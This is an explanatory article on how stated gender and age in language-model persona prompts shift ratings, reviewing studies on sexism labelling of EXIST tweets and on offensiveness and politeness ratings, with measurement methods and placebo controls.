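# Stated gender and age in language model persona prompts: effects on ratings and stereotyped outputs

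## What a persona prompt is and how its effect on ratings is measured

A large language model is a program that generates text by continuing the text it receives, called the prompt. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described person, such as a woman aged 65. Researchers use persona prompts to try out survey questions before paying for human respondents, to rate online comments from more than one point of view, and to populate social simulations. According to the literature review in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026), most of these studies use much the same personal details: country, gender, age and education. A personal detail included in the prompt is called a stated attribute.

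A short persona prompt might read:

> You are a woman aged 65. How offensive is the comment below, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely)? Answer with one number.

The baseline prompt is the same text with the stated attributes left out:

> How offensive is the comment below, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely)? Answer with one number.

Prompts in actual use tend to be longer. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, asked models how a person of gender "Female" and age "25 - 34", with a given race, education and political affiliation, would rate the toxicity of a text, then ran the same task without the profile. An age range used to represent everyone in it, such as 25–34, is called an age bin. Wording varies a lot between studies, and Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found that it affects the results.

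### Whose gender and age

The words "a woman aged 65" can describe three different people. In the prompt above, they describe the rater, whose role the model plays. If the task is a questionnaire, the model in this role is a simulated respondent. The words can also describe the user, as in "I am a woman of 65. Which of these jobs should I apply for?" Or they can describe a person the model has to judge, such as a job applicant whose CV it scores.

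Whether a stated gender or age should affect a model's output depends on whether it describes a rater, a person being evaluated or the user. A model playing a 65-year-old woman should change its rating if women of that age do rate differently. A model scoring CVs should, in most settings, give the same CV the same score whatever the applicant's gender. When the description is of the user, the answer depends on the request, since age matters to a question about pensions but hardly at all to one about grammar. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes fairness towards the user, which it calls first-person fairness, from fairness towards people being evaluated, such as job candidates. Earlier research on algorithmic fairness had concentrated on the candidates, although people may well use chatbots more often to write their own CVs than to screen other people's.

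### From probabilities to a shift

A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability that depends on all the text before it. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the words "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. If "eat" replaces "come", "bananas" becomes more likely than "home". Similarly, when a prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 5, the model gives each number a probability. A persona adds words before the question, which changes those probabilities without changing the model itself.

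Researchers can estimate the probability of each answer in several ways. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took the model's probability for each answer letter, ignored every other continuation, and rescaled the letter probabilities to add up to one. Researchers can also put the same question to the model many times and count the answers, or ask it what percentage of a group would choose each option. The results depend on the method. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a benchmark by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which asking for percentages came closest to human answers. Models that could describe a group's opinions correctly in this way often failed to reproduce them when they answered as one member of the group at a time.

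Once the probabilities are known, the average rating is the sum of each rating multiplied by its probability:

average = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

The shift is the difference between two such averages, one with a stated attribute added or changed and one without. Some invented numbers for the offensiveness question:

| Rating | Baseline prompt | "You are a woman aged 65" |
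|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.55 |

The shift is 3.55 − 3.25 = 0.30. Whether that is large depends on how much people's ratings usually vary. If human answers to the question have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of 1, the shift is 0.3 standard deviations. Dividing by the human standard deviation also lets us compare shifts on different scales, such as a five-point scale and a hundred-point one.

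The most likely rating in the table goes from 3 to 4. A researcher who records only the model's top answer would therefore see a change of a whole point, although the average moved by less than a third of a point. On another comment, the same shift in the average might not change the top answer. Beck and colleagues counted how often the label changed when they added profiles to the prompt. In extreme cases, with a small model called Dolly-V2, more than 80 per cent of labels changed. This count does not measure the direction or size of the changes.

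An average rating doesn't measure how much the ratings vary. A model that always answers 3 has the same average as one that answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half.

Comparing a persona prompt with the baseline prompt also mixes several effects. Going from no persona to "a woman aged 65" adds a gender, an age and a role for the model to play. If "a man aged 65" gives an average of 3.45, then only 0.10 of the 0.30 comes from the difference between "woman" and "man", and the remaining 0.20 comes from the age or the presence of a persona. A counterfactual swap avoids this problem by changing one stated attribute and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), a study of cultural values with American and Saudi personas, calculates female-minus-male differences only between personas with the same country, language and age.

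Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, used swaps for 57 attributes on questions with two possible answers. These questions have no average rating, so they compared log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of answer A's probability to answer B's. If a swap raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6, the log odds rise from 0 to about 0.41, an effect of about 0.41.

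The effect of swapping a trait also depends on what else the prompt contains. When Zhou and colleagues changed traits within a long, detailed profile, models that had not yet had their final training showed only 2 to 10 per cent of the effect that the same traits had alone. A large shift from a one-line persona therefore does not reliably predict the effect of the same words in a full biography.

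### How much of the variation a group explains

Two groups can have different averages and still overlap almost completely. Eta-squared (η²) is the share of the total variation in answers accounted for by differences between group averages. It ranges from 0, where knowing the group doesn't help predict the answer, to 1, where the group completely determines the answer.

Suppose four women rate a comment 3, 4, 4 and 5, and four men rate it 2, 3, 3 and 4. The women average 4, the men 3, and all eight together 3.5. The squared distances of the eight ratings from 3.5 add up to 6. Replacing each rating with its group's average puts every rating 0.5 away from 3.5, so the squared distances then add up to 8 × 0.25, or 2. Eta-squared is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33, so gender accounts for a third of the variation in these eight ratings.

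Suppose a model plays the same eight people and answers 4 for every woman and 3 for every man. The gap between the averages is still one point, as it is among the people, but eta-squared rises to 1. A check that compared only the averages would find no difference between the model and the people. But the model's answers don't vary within each group, and gender alone determines them, which is what makes an output stereotyped. To detect such cases, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, calculate eta-squared the same way for the model and for people, then subtract the human figure from the model's. A positive result means that the attribute explains a larger share of the variation in the model's answers than in people's.

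A modest gap between group averages gives a very small η². For two groups of equal size whose averages differ by *d* within-group standard deviations, η² = d² ÷ (d² + 4). A gap of 0.3 standard deviations gives 0.09 ÷ 4.09, or roughly 2 per cent.

Human data on rating tasks mostly lie in this low range. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used regression to measure how much of the variation in ten collections of human ratings, on subjects such as toxicity and politeness, was explained by the raters' recorded characteristics. All the characteristics together, which in some collections included attitudes as well as demographics, never explained more than 10.6 per cent, compared with about 72 per cent for the 2012 US presidential vote, where the predictors included political attitudes. So a model that barely reacts to gender when it rates a comment may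 be behaving correctly. Hu and Collier also ran six models, all from 2023 or earlier, with and without the raters' details. On three collections with five-point scales, the details reduced the average error by 0.05 to 0.22 points, which is about as much as one could hope for when the characteristics explain so little.

### Movement, direction and size

Three separate tests check whether a rating changes when a stated attribute changes, whether it changes in the same direction as people's answers, and whether it changes by the right amount. Only the first can be done without a human reference, meaning answers to the same question from real people with the same attribute.

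In the invented example, changing "man" to "woman" at age 65 raised the model's average rating by 0.10. Suppose real women of that age average 3.60 on the question and real men average 3.40. The human gap is then 0.20, so the model's gap is in the right direction but half the size. This is one kind of flattening, because the model's two groups differ less than the real ones. If the human gap were 0.05, the model's gap would be an exaggeration.

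A model's answers can change with the persona but often in the wrong direction. Zhou and colleagues compared models with American survey data and found that they got the direction of differences between groups right only 57 to 70 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95 per cent of the time, so flaws in the survey explain little of the shortfall. In six of eight comparisons between versions of a model, the version that reacted more strongly to personas matched people's answers less well.

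A simple correction fixed nearly all of that last problem. It adjusts how extreme a model's probabilities are with a single number, which the researchers set using some human answers. The correction doesn't change the order of the groups, so if the model puts men above women on a question where women are actually higher, men stay above women. In this sense, errors in size are easier to fix than errors in direction. The models were small open ones, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to the largest systems.

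The human counterpart of a counterfactual swap is the difference between two groups of people. A baseline prompt doesn't represent any particular group, and there is no reason to expect its average rating to equal the population's. People of 65 also differ from people of 30 in income, health, schooling and much else. This may not matter for a one-line persona, since the model should arguably reproduce the overall gap between age groups. When a long profile already specifies income and schooling, the fair comparison is between people of different ages who have similar incomes and schooling.

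### Where the method came from

Argyle and colleagues ran the best-known early version of this approach. For each real respondent in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, they wrote a short first-person backstory with gender, age, race, party, political ideology and a few other facts. They gave each backstory to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and measured how likely it was to complete a sentence about the person's vote with each candidate. They called the result a silicon sample. For the 2016 election, the correlation between the model's votes and the real ones was 0.92 overall, 0.93 among men, 0.92 among women, and between 0.90 and 0.93 in each of four age groups.

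The backstories behind those figures also gave the person's party and ideology, so the figures don't isolate the effect of gender and age. When the researchers removed items from the backstories to see which ones mattered, party was more useful than ideology. Among pure independents, who have no party to go by, the correlation was 0.41 in 2016 and 0.02 in 2020, although their backstories still gave gender and age. (Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict.) A high correlation among women therefore shows mainly that the model could predict how Republican and Democratic women vote, and is weak evidence about the effect of the word "woman".

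A later test on European Social Survey data is much less favourable. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.027 between the model's answers and those of individuals, compared with 0.210 for a simple regression on age, gender, education, income and left–right position.

Santurkar and colleagues studied opinions in general rather than votes, using 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls and nine models. Their score compares the whole spread of answers, so it captures differences that averages can miss. They calculate how many scale steps the probabilities would have to move to turn one set of answers into the other, divide by the largest possible distance, and subtract the result from 1. For the two columns in the table above, that gives 1 − 0.30 ÷ 4 = 0.925. A small difference in this score can therefore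 reflect an appreciable shift in answers.

They then described a target group in the prompt and checked whether the model's answers matched that group's opinions better. The test was generous, since they tried three ways of describing the group and counted whichever worked best on each question. Most models improved modestly, usually by about the same amount for every group, so the groups that a model had matched poorly still lagged behind the others. The 22 target groups included men and women but no age groups, even though people over 65 were among those whose opinions the models had matched worst without a persona.

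## Labelling tweets as sexist in the role of a man or woman of a given age

Women and men from three age groups labelled every tweet in EXIST, a collection of English and Spanish tweets. Researchers can therefore compare a model's gender and age personas with people who labelled the same tweets. *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for five models.

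### The tweets and the people who labelled them

EXIST began as a competition in detecting sexism automatically. Its organisers, Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2023), describe in *Overview of EXIST 2023* how they collected tweets by searching for phrases that often appear in sexist remarks or in complaints about them. They recruited annotators, the people who label the data, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Six people labelled each tweet, one man and one woman from each of three age groups of very unequal width (18–22, 23–45 and 46+).

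The annotators answered "yes" if a tweet was sexist, described a sexist situation or criticised sexist behaviour, and "no" otherwise. For example, a teacher's tweet about a boy who couldn't believe he had lost a race to a girl counts as a "yes". The annotators were therefore judging whether a tweet has to do with sexism, which probably leaves less room for personal differences than judging how offensive it is.

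Magnossão de Paula and colleagues used 7,958 of these tweets, with 47,748 labels. Women labelled 45.9 per cent of them sexist and men 45.2 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The youngest group used the label less often (43.6 per cent) than the middle group (46.6) or the oldest (46.5). These differences were statistically significant but tiny. Age explains less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in labels (measured by eta-squared), so a model that imitated the age groups perfectly would answer "yes" about equally often for each.

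### Measuring agreement tweet by tweet

Two groups can use a label equally often and still apply it to different tweets. To compare labels tweet by tweet, the study used Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people judge ten items and disagree on four, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. Their 20 answers include 14 noes and 6 yeses. Two answers drawn at random from these would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.442, or 0.095, although the two people agreed on 60 per cent of the items.

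In EXIST, alpha between women's and men's labels is 0.477, and between pairs of age groups it ranges from 0.436 to 0.463. The first figure may not reflect a gap between the sexes, because two women might disagree just as much. Three women labelled every tweet, so the data could show whether they do, but the study reports only a figure of 1.000 for women with women, which comes from comparing the same set of labels with itself.

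### A persona that is also an expert

The prompt first describes the model as "an expert linguist specializing in detecting sexism in social media texts". It then assigns a sex or an age group, gives the same three-part definition of sexism as the annotators' guidelines, and asks for a YES or NO answer. The researchers tested gender and age separately, so no persona combined them, as "a woman over 45" would.

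The linguist role complicates the comparison because the human reference group consists of paid volunteers from the general public, not linguists. Experts would probably also apply a definition in much the same way whatever their gender, so a model that ignored the gender in its prompt could be playing the role quite well.

In *When in Doubt, Consult*, Alajmi and Pergola (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B label EXIST tweets in six roles and scored its answers against the majority label. With a simple role description, the model scored 0.439 as a linguist and 0.442 as an ordinary person. Fuller descriptions brought the scores to 0.446 and 0.459, and adding a formal definition of sexism raised them to 0.584 and 0.561. In this comparison, the definition affected the scores far more than the profession did. The study did not test whether an expert role weakens the effect of a stated gender, which is the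 main concern here.

The way Magnossão de Paula and colleagues chose their prompt may also have reduced the personas' effect. They tried three candidates on 20 tweets, kept the one on which three models agreed most often, and had another model refine it. Wording that gets the same answer from different models may also get the same answer from different personas.

### Gender personas

Without a persona, all five models agreed more with women than with men:

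| Model and persona | Alpha with women | Alpha with men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, none | 0.415 | 0.371 | 0.044 |
| GPT-3.5, female | 0.398 | 0.358 | 0.040 |
| GPT-3.5, male | 0.404 | 0.360 | 0.044 |
| GPT-4, none | 0.365 | 0.325 | 0.040 |
| GPT-4, female | 0.401 | 0.360 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, male | 0.372 | 0.336 | 0.036 |
| GPT-4o, none | 0.228 | 0.191 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, female | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.036 |
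| GPT-4o, male | 0.213 | 0.172 | 0.041 |
| Mistral, none | 0.353 | 0.310 | 0.043 |
| Mistral, female | 0.363 | 0.326 | 0.037 |
| Mistral, male | 0.330 | 0.293 | 0.037 |
| Qwen, none | 0.378 | 0.345 | 0.033 |
| Qwen, female | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.035 |
| Qwen, male | 0.382 | 0.347 | 0.035 |

The female persona raised GPT-4's agreement with women from 0.365 to 0.401 and its agreement with men almost as much, from 0.325 to 0.360. The male persona raised agreement with men less than the female persona did, to only 0.336.

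The gap between the two alphas barely changed with the persona, from 0.040 to 0.041. If the persona had given the model a woman's view of these tweets, the gap should have grown, because on tweets where women and men disagree, any move towards the women's label is a move away from the men's. The improvement must have come mainly from tweets on which women and men agree, and the model doesn't need a female viewpoint to label more of those correctly.

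The other models' results are consistent with this interpretation. The gap is between 0.033 and 0.044 in every row of the table. Swapping "male" for "female" widens it by 0.005 in GPT-4, narrows it by 0.005 in GPT-4o and by 0.004 in GPT-3.5, and leaves it unchanged in Mistral and Qwen. In all five models, the persona that agreed better with women also agreed better with men.

One plausible explanation is that the extra words change how often a model answers "yes". Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, found that an untuned GPT-4.1 mini, given a short prompt without the three-part definition, answered "yes" to only 14–15 per cent of English EXIST tweets. The annotators averaged about 42 per cent. When a model answers "yes" so much less often than the annotators, anything that makes it say "yes" more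 often is likely to bring its labels closer to those of all the annotators. It is unclear whether this happened in GPT-4, because Magnossão de Paula and colleagues don't report how often their models answered "yes".

Other models' answers without a persona also match women's labels more closely than men's. *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism* (Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy, 2025) ran two small models on the same 7,958 tweets and correlated the share of "yes" answers with the annotators' share. The correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.546 with women and 0.520 with men, and for Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B it was 0.563 and 0.543.

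Magnossão de Paula and colleagues call the models' closer agreement with women's labels a gender bias, but it could also arise if women applied the guidelines more consistently than men, since any competent classifier would then agree with women more. Measuring how much the women agreed with each other, and how much the men did, would help distinguish the two explanations. All seven models were compared with the same human labels, so a quirk in those labels would affect the results for every model.

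### Age personas

Before any age persona, the models had no common favourite. GPT-3.5 and Mistral agreed most with annotators over 45, Qwen with the middle group and GPT-4o with the youngest, while GPT-4 was level between the two younger groups. Adding an age moved GPT-4 and GPT-4o in opposite directions:

| Model and persona | Alpha with 18–22 | Alpha with 23–45 | Alpha with 46+ |
|---|---|---|---|
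| GPT-4, none | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.404 |
| GPT-4, 18–22 | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.452 |
| GPT-4, 23–45 | 0.446 | 0.484 | 0.430 |
| GPT-4, 46+ | 0.463 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| GPT-4o, none | 0.316 | 0.290 | 0.278 |
| GPT-4o, 18–22 | 0.286 | 0.261 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o, 23–45 | 0.302 | 0.272 | 0.265 |
| GPT-4o, 46+ | 0.302 | 0.271 | 0.262 |

Giving GPT-4 any of the ages raised its agreement with all three groups, while giving GPT-4o any of them lowered it. When the prompt described GPT-4o as aged 18–22, its agreement with real people of that age fell from 0.316 to 0.286, a larger drop than when the prompt gave either of the other ages.

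A fairer test ignores the baseline and compares the three personas' agreement with annotators in each age group. If personas worked, the persona of the same age as the annotators would have the highest agreement. Across five models and three age groups, this happens in 6 of 15 cases, when guessing would give 5. The 18–22 persona never has the highest agreement with annotators aged 18–22. The result closest to a real effect is for GPT-4's 23–45 persona, which has the highest agreement of the three with annotators aged 23–45 and the lowest with the other two age groups.

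Magnossão de Paula and colleagues conclude that demographic personas have "inconsistent and unpredictable effects". They slightly overstate Mistral's results by listing it among the models that agreed more with each age group when the prompt named it. In their own figures, Mistral's agreement with the over-45s fell from 0.392 to 0.383 under the matching persona.

### How far to trust the differences

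These differences are small. If GPT-4 and the women both answered "yes" about 45 per cent of the time, the rise in alpha from 0.365 to 0.401 would mean matching labels on roughly 70.4 per cent of tweets instead of 68.6. The study reports confidence intervals narrower than 0.001, which is hard to believe. With about 8,000 tweets, sampling error alone should be at least ±0.01, although comparisons between two prompts on the same tweets will be somewhat more precise.

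GPT-4's baseline scores, without a persona, are 0.365 and 0.325 when the researchers group the annotators by gender, but between 0.404 and 0.421 when they group the same annotators by age. This difference is larger than the effect of either gender persona. It could come from separate runs of the model or from a different way of combining labels within a group, but the researchers address neither possibility. Comparisons within the gender table or within the age table are therefore safer than comparisons between them.

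The design also lacks a placebo attribute, an irrelevant detail that would show how much any added line changes the labels. And it rests on one prompt. Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues tried three persona wordings with Llama 3.1 8B, and for personas with gender, age and country the average correlation with the annotators ranged from 0.357 to 0.555 depending on the wording. In their main comparison, a gender persona cut Llama's overall correlation from 0.587 to 0.413 and reversed its lean, so that it tracked men more closely than women. Gemini's rose slightly, from 0.610 to 0.623. (They counted refusals to answer as "sexist", which may account for some of Llama's drop.)

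### Other models on the same tweets

More detailed personas have not done much better. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) gave models an annotator's gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. On English tweets, accuracy fell from 76 to 75 per cent for GPT-4o and from 66 to 64 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. On Spanish tweets, GPT-4o gained two points and Llama lost six. Each language had fewer than 400 test tweets, so a difference of one or two points comes from only a handful of tweets.

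Their analysis of the human labels helps to explain why there was so little to gain. They fitted a statistical model that separates the effects of the tweet, the individual annotator and the annotator's demographic group, and found no significant effect of gender or age. The estimated difference between women and men was 0.055 in log odds, while the standard deviation among individual annotators was about 2.4, more than forty times as large. Knowing that an annotator is a woman therefore barely helps to predict how she will label a tweet.

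Tahaei and Bergler (2024), in *Analysis of Annotator Demographics in Sexism Detection*, seem to contradict this. They trained a small language model on EXIST, and adding annotators' age and gender to the text raised its F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) from 0.78 to 0.81. But the model was predicting the majority label, and every tweet has annotators from the same six combinations of gender and age, so those details can't help predict it. The score more likely rose because the version with demographics was trained on each tweet six times as often.

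Using a newer model has not been enough to match the annotators. Alajmi and Pergola report an F1 of 0.735 for GPT-5.2 without a persona, about the same as the much older Qwen2.5 72B. They did not vary gender or age in isolation, and the closest recent evidence on that comes from hate speech. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) reports alpha between personas. Between male and female personas, it was 0.85 in GPT-OSS-120B and 0.84 in Mistral Medium, and between personas of different ages it was 0.86 and 0.87. Agreement was lower in Qwen3 32B, at 0.66 for gender and 0.61 for age. Political personas agreed much less in Mistral Medium, at 0.57, so that model's labels can change with the persona even though gender and age had little effect.

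Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) grouped EXIST annotators by behaviour rather than by demographics, mainly using how often they answered "yes". That rate ranged from 10.5 to 93 per cent among the English annotators. Gender and age were almost unrelated to the three clusters. Prompts describing each cluster's labelling style raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's combined answer, measured against the majority label, only from 72.5 to 74.5 per cent. Training a separate copy of the model on each cluster's labels raised it to about 90 per cent.

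## Rating offensiveness and politeness, with irrelevant details as a control

A persona prompt may change a rating because of what the stated attribute means, or simply because the prompt contains extra words. Researchers can check by adding a placebo attribute, such as a house number, which the EXIST study did not do. If the house number changes the ratings as much as a gender does, the size of the gender shift is not evidence that the model is responding to gender.

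Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, proposed using irrelevant cues as a control in research on culture. They gave four models both relevant and irrelevant cues, and asked some questions that ought to depend on culture and some that ought not to. Every model except GPT-4 varied significantly in its answers to both kinds of question. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, then used irrelevant details as placebos to test personas with a stated gender and age.

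### The human ratings

Their human reference is POPQUORN, a collection of ratings that Pei and Jurgens (2023) gathered for *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* The raters were Americans recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race. For one task, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. For another, 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails. Some emails came from the archives of the energy company Enron, and the rest were versions that other participants had rewritten to sound more polite.

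Men and women gave almost identical ratings. Women's offensiveness ratings were 0.02 points lower than men's, which was not significant, and their politeness ratings were 0.04 points lower, a small but significant difference.

Age mattered more, but without a steady trend. Compared with the youngest group (18–24), people aged 25 to 39 rated the comments 0.14 to 0.19 points less offensive, people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points more offensive, and people over 65 only 0.12 points more. Every older group rated the emails more polite than the youngest did, by 0.08 to 0.3 points. A few unusually strict raters in their early sixties could have produced the jump at 60, because the ten age bins average only about 26 people each (262 in total) and the analysis allowed for differences between comments but not between individual raters.

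So a model that imitated these people well would hardly change its ratings based on the persona's gender. It would rate emails as somewhat more polite when the persona was past their mid-twenties.

### House numbers and star signs

Schäfer and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three types of prompt. The demographic prompt described a person who had rated the text by their gender, race, age, occupation and education. The placebo prompt listed a randomly chosen height, star sign, house number, favourite colour and thing the person enjoys (food, sleep or friends). The baseline prompt either included no details or described "a person of any gender, any race, any age" and so on.

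They then averaged the absolute difference between each rating and the baseline rating of the same text. The last row below averages their figures for the placebo prompts.

| Details in the prompt | GPT-4o, offensiveness | Claude, offensiveness | GPT-4o, politeness | Claude, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic, all raters | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Demographic, men | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
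| Demographic, women | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Irrelevant | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The irrelevant details changed both models' offensiveness ratings more than the demographic details did, and changed their politeness ratings about as much. Some of these changes may be random, because the researchers ran each prompt once using the models' default settings, which normally involve some randomness. Repeating the baseline prompt would have shown how much the ratings vary when the prompt stays the same.

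Schäfer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that demographic details have a systematic effect and placebos do not. They base this on patterns within each row rather than on overall size, arguing that one star sign moves the ratings about as much as another, whereas some demographic groups stand out.

For gender, the figures don't support this. The distances for men and women differ by at most 0.02 points. In GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings, the distances for people who enjoy food and people who enjoy sleep also differ by 0.02. The researchers highlight non-binary personas, which moved GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings by 0.29. But that figure is based on only 124 ratings, and the star sign Cancer also moved them by 0.29, based on 383 ratings.

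The evidence for an effect of age is stronger, but only for Claude's politeness ratings, one of the four combinations of model and task. These ratings moved by 0.16 points for personas aged 18–24, 0.21 for those aged 40–44 and 0.26 for those over 65. No placebo detail moved them by more than 0.21. This looks like a response to what the words mean, although the same prompts also gave an occupation, and "retired" had nearly as large an effect (0.25). GPT-4o showed no such trend, and neither did Claude on offensiveness. The figures give the size of each change but not its direction, so it is unclear whether Claude's older personas found the emails more polite, as real older raters did.

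Height is an imperfect control, since a height of 200 cm suggests a man. Claude's offensiveness ratings shifted slightly more for personas of 190 cm and above (0.22 to 0.24) than for shorter ones (0.19 to 0.20). This difference was larger than the one between male and female personas.

Without a persona, both models' offensiveness ratings were further from those of older raters, by roughly 0.01 points per year of age. This distance did not differ significantly between men and women. The study compares persona ratings only with baseline ratings, so it does not show whether age personas narrowed the age gap.

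### Earlier tests without a placebo

Two earlier studies did compare persona ratings with human ones. Beck and colleagues tested 17 models on seven collections of texts labelled for toxicity, hate speech, sentiment or stance (the author's position on an issue). Personas improved the two best models' results on toxicity and sentiment. The largest gain was in OPT-IML's accuracy on sentiment, which rose from 27 to 35 per cent. Accuracy on stance fell by one to five percentage points.

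Only two of the seven collections included details about their own raters. For the other five, the researchers borrowed profiles from people who had rated one of the toxicity collections. Accuracy on a set of comments from news sites still rose by three and six points, and knowing the raters can't explain that gain because the personas described people from a different study. Majority voting might explain some of it, because the researchers pooled the answers of five personas and compared the result with a single baseline answer.

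Using each rater's real profile to predict that rater's own label raised accuracy by one to four points in the two best models, but accuracy stayed below 50 per cent. Paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the persona had a larger effect, changing 14 per cent of InstructGPT's sentiment labels and 35 per cent of OPT-IML's.

Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, tested the effect of gender alone, using POPQUORN. They asked nine models how "a person" would rate a text, then how a man or a woman would, and measured whether the answer moved closer to that group's average rating. Across the models, two tasks and two genders, the error fell significantly in 12 of 36 comparisons, rose significantly in 12 and did not change significantly in 12.

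The effect of naming a gender can be arbitrary. Naming a man in the prompt reduced Mistral 7B's error on offensiveness by 0.065 points and naming a woman increased it by 0.104, although men and women gave nearly identical average ratings (1.88 and 1.89). Refusals also affect some results. GPT-3.5 gave no valid offensiveness rating for 4 per cent of comments when the prompt named a man and 17 per cent when it named a woman, so its errors for men and women come from different sets of comments. Sun and colleagues did not test age.

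### A ceiling on what a persona can add

The human ratings limit how much a persona could help. Hu and Collier calculated that raters' recorded characteristics explain 2.9 per cent of the variation in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and 1.4 per cent in its politeness ratings. Differences between the texts explain 29 and 44 per cent of the variation. The rest, more than half in both tasks, comes from individual taste, mood, carelessness and other factors the researchers did not record.

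A model that perfectly predicted every comment's average offensiveness would still leave 71 per cent of the variation in ratings unexplained. If it also made perfect use of the raters' characteristics given in the persona, it would leave 68.1 per cent. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variation, so it would fall by about 2 per cent (√(68.1 ÷ 71) ≈ 0.98). For politeness, the same calculation gives a reduction of just over 1 per cent. Gender and age alone must account for less, because these figures also cover characteristics such as race and education.

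The regression behind these figures adds up the effect of each characteristic separately, so it misses effects that appear only in combination, for instance among older women. The true ceiling is therefore probably somewhat higher, but models have not reached even the regression's level. Hu and Collier tried personas on 21 questions from an American election survey, each with two sets of personal details. No model beat the regression, which had the advantage of being fitted to the human answers. The best model captured 81 per cent of the variation that the regression explained. Where the regression explained less than a tenth of the variation in answers, models often captured none, and it explains far less than a tenth in both POPQUORN tasks.

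The ceiling applies only to what a model gains from knowing about the rater, so if a persona improves predictions by more than that, something else must be responsible. On one collection of toxicity ratings, personas raised the share of variation that Llama 2 70B explained from 17 to 40 per cent, although the raters' characteristics accounted for only about 3 per cent. Most likely the longer prompt improved the answers of a model that handled the question badly without a persona. For GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, the share fell from 56 to 53 per cent.

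A persona that barely helps to predict one woman's rating of a text could still help to estimate women's average rating, because individual differences largely cancel out across many people.

### Which groups gain and which lose

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this on both POPQUORN tasks and a third task, in which people rated how intimate tweets were. The three tasks had 43,402 ratings from 971 people in all, taken from a larger set assembled for *Beyond Demographics* (2025). The 23 models they tested have 4 to 70 billion parameters and belong to the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, OLMo and Qwen families. Eleven are base models, trained only to continue text, and twelve are instruct models, trained further to follow instructions.

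Each persona stated one or two attributes, chosen from gender, age (in eight bins), race and education. The researchers used the 0-to-1 score of Santurkar and colleagues to compare the model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings that the named group gave the same text. A persona helps if its score is higher than the baseline prompt's.

The writer of one Reddit comment complains, with some swearing, about old men who make laws on what women can do with their bodies. Of the four men who rated its offensiveness, two chose 2 and two chose 3. Of the four women, two chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5, so both groups averaged 2.5. With no persona, Llama 3.1 70B put nearly all its probability on 3 and 4, which scored 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women. The male persona shifted probability towards 2 and raised the score against the men to 0.91. The female persona put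 84 per cent on "not offensive at all", but scored only 0.67 against the women because their ratings were too divided for any single rating to represent them.

Across all texts, personas improved agreement with people's ratings for ten of the eleven base models. Of the twelve instruct models, five improved, two didn't change and five got worse, and the average effect was near zero. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall but gained no more from personas.

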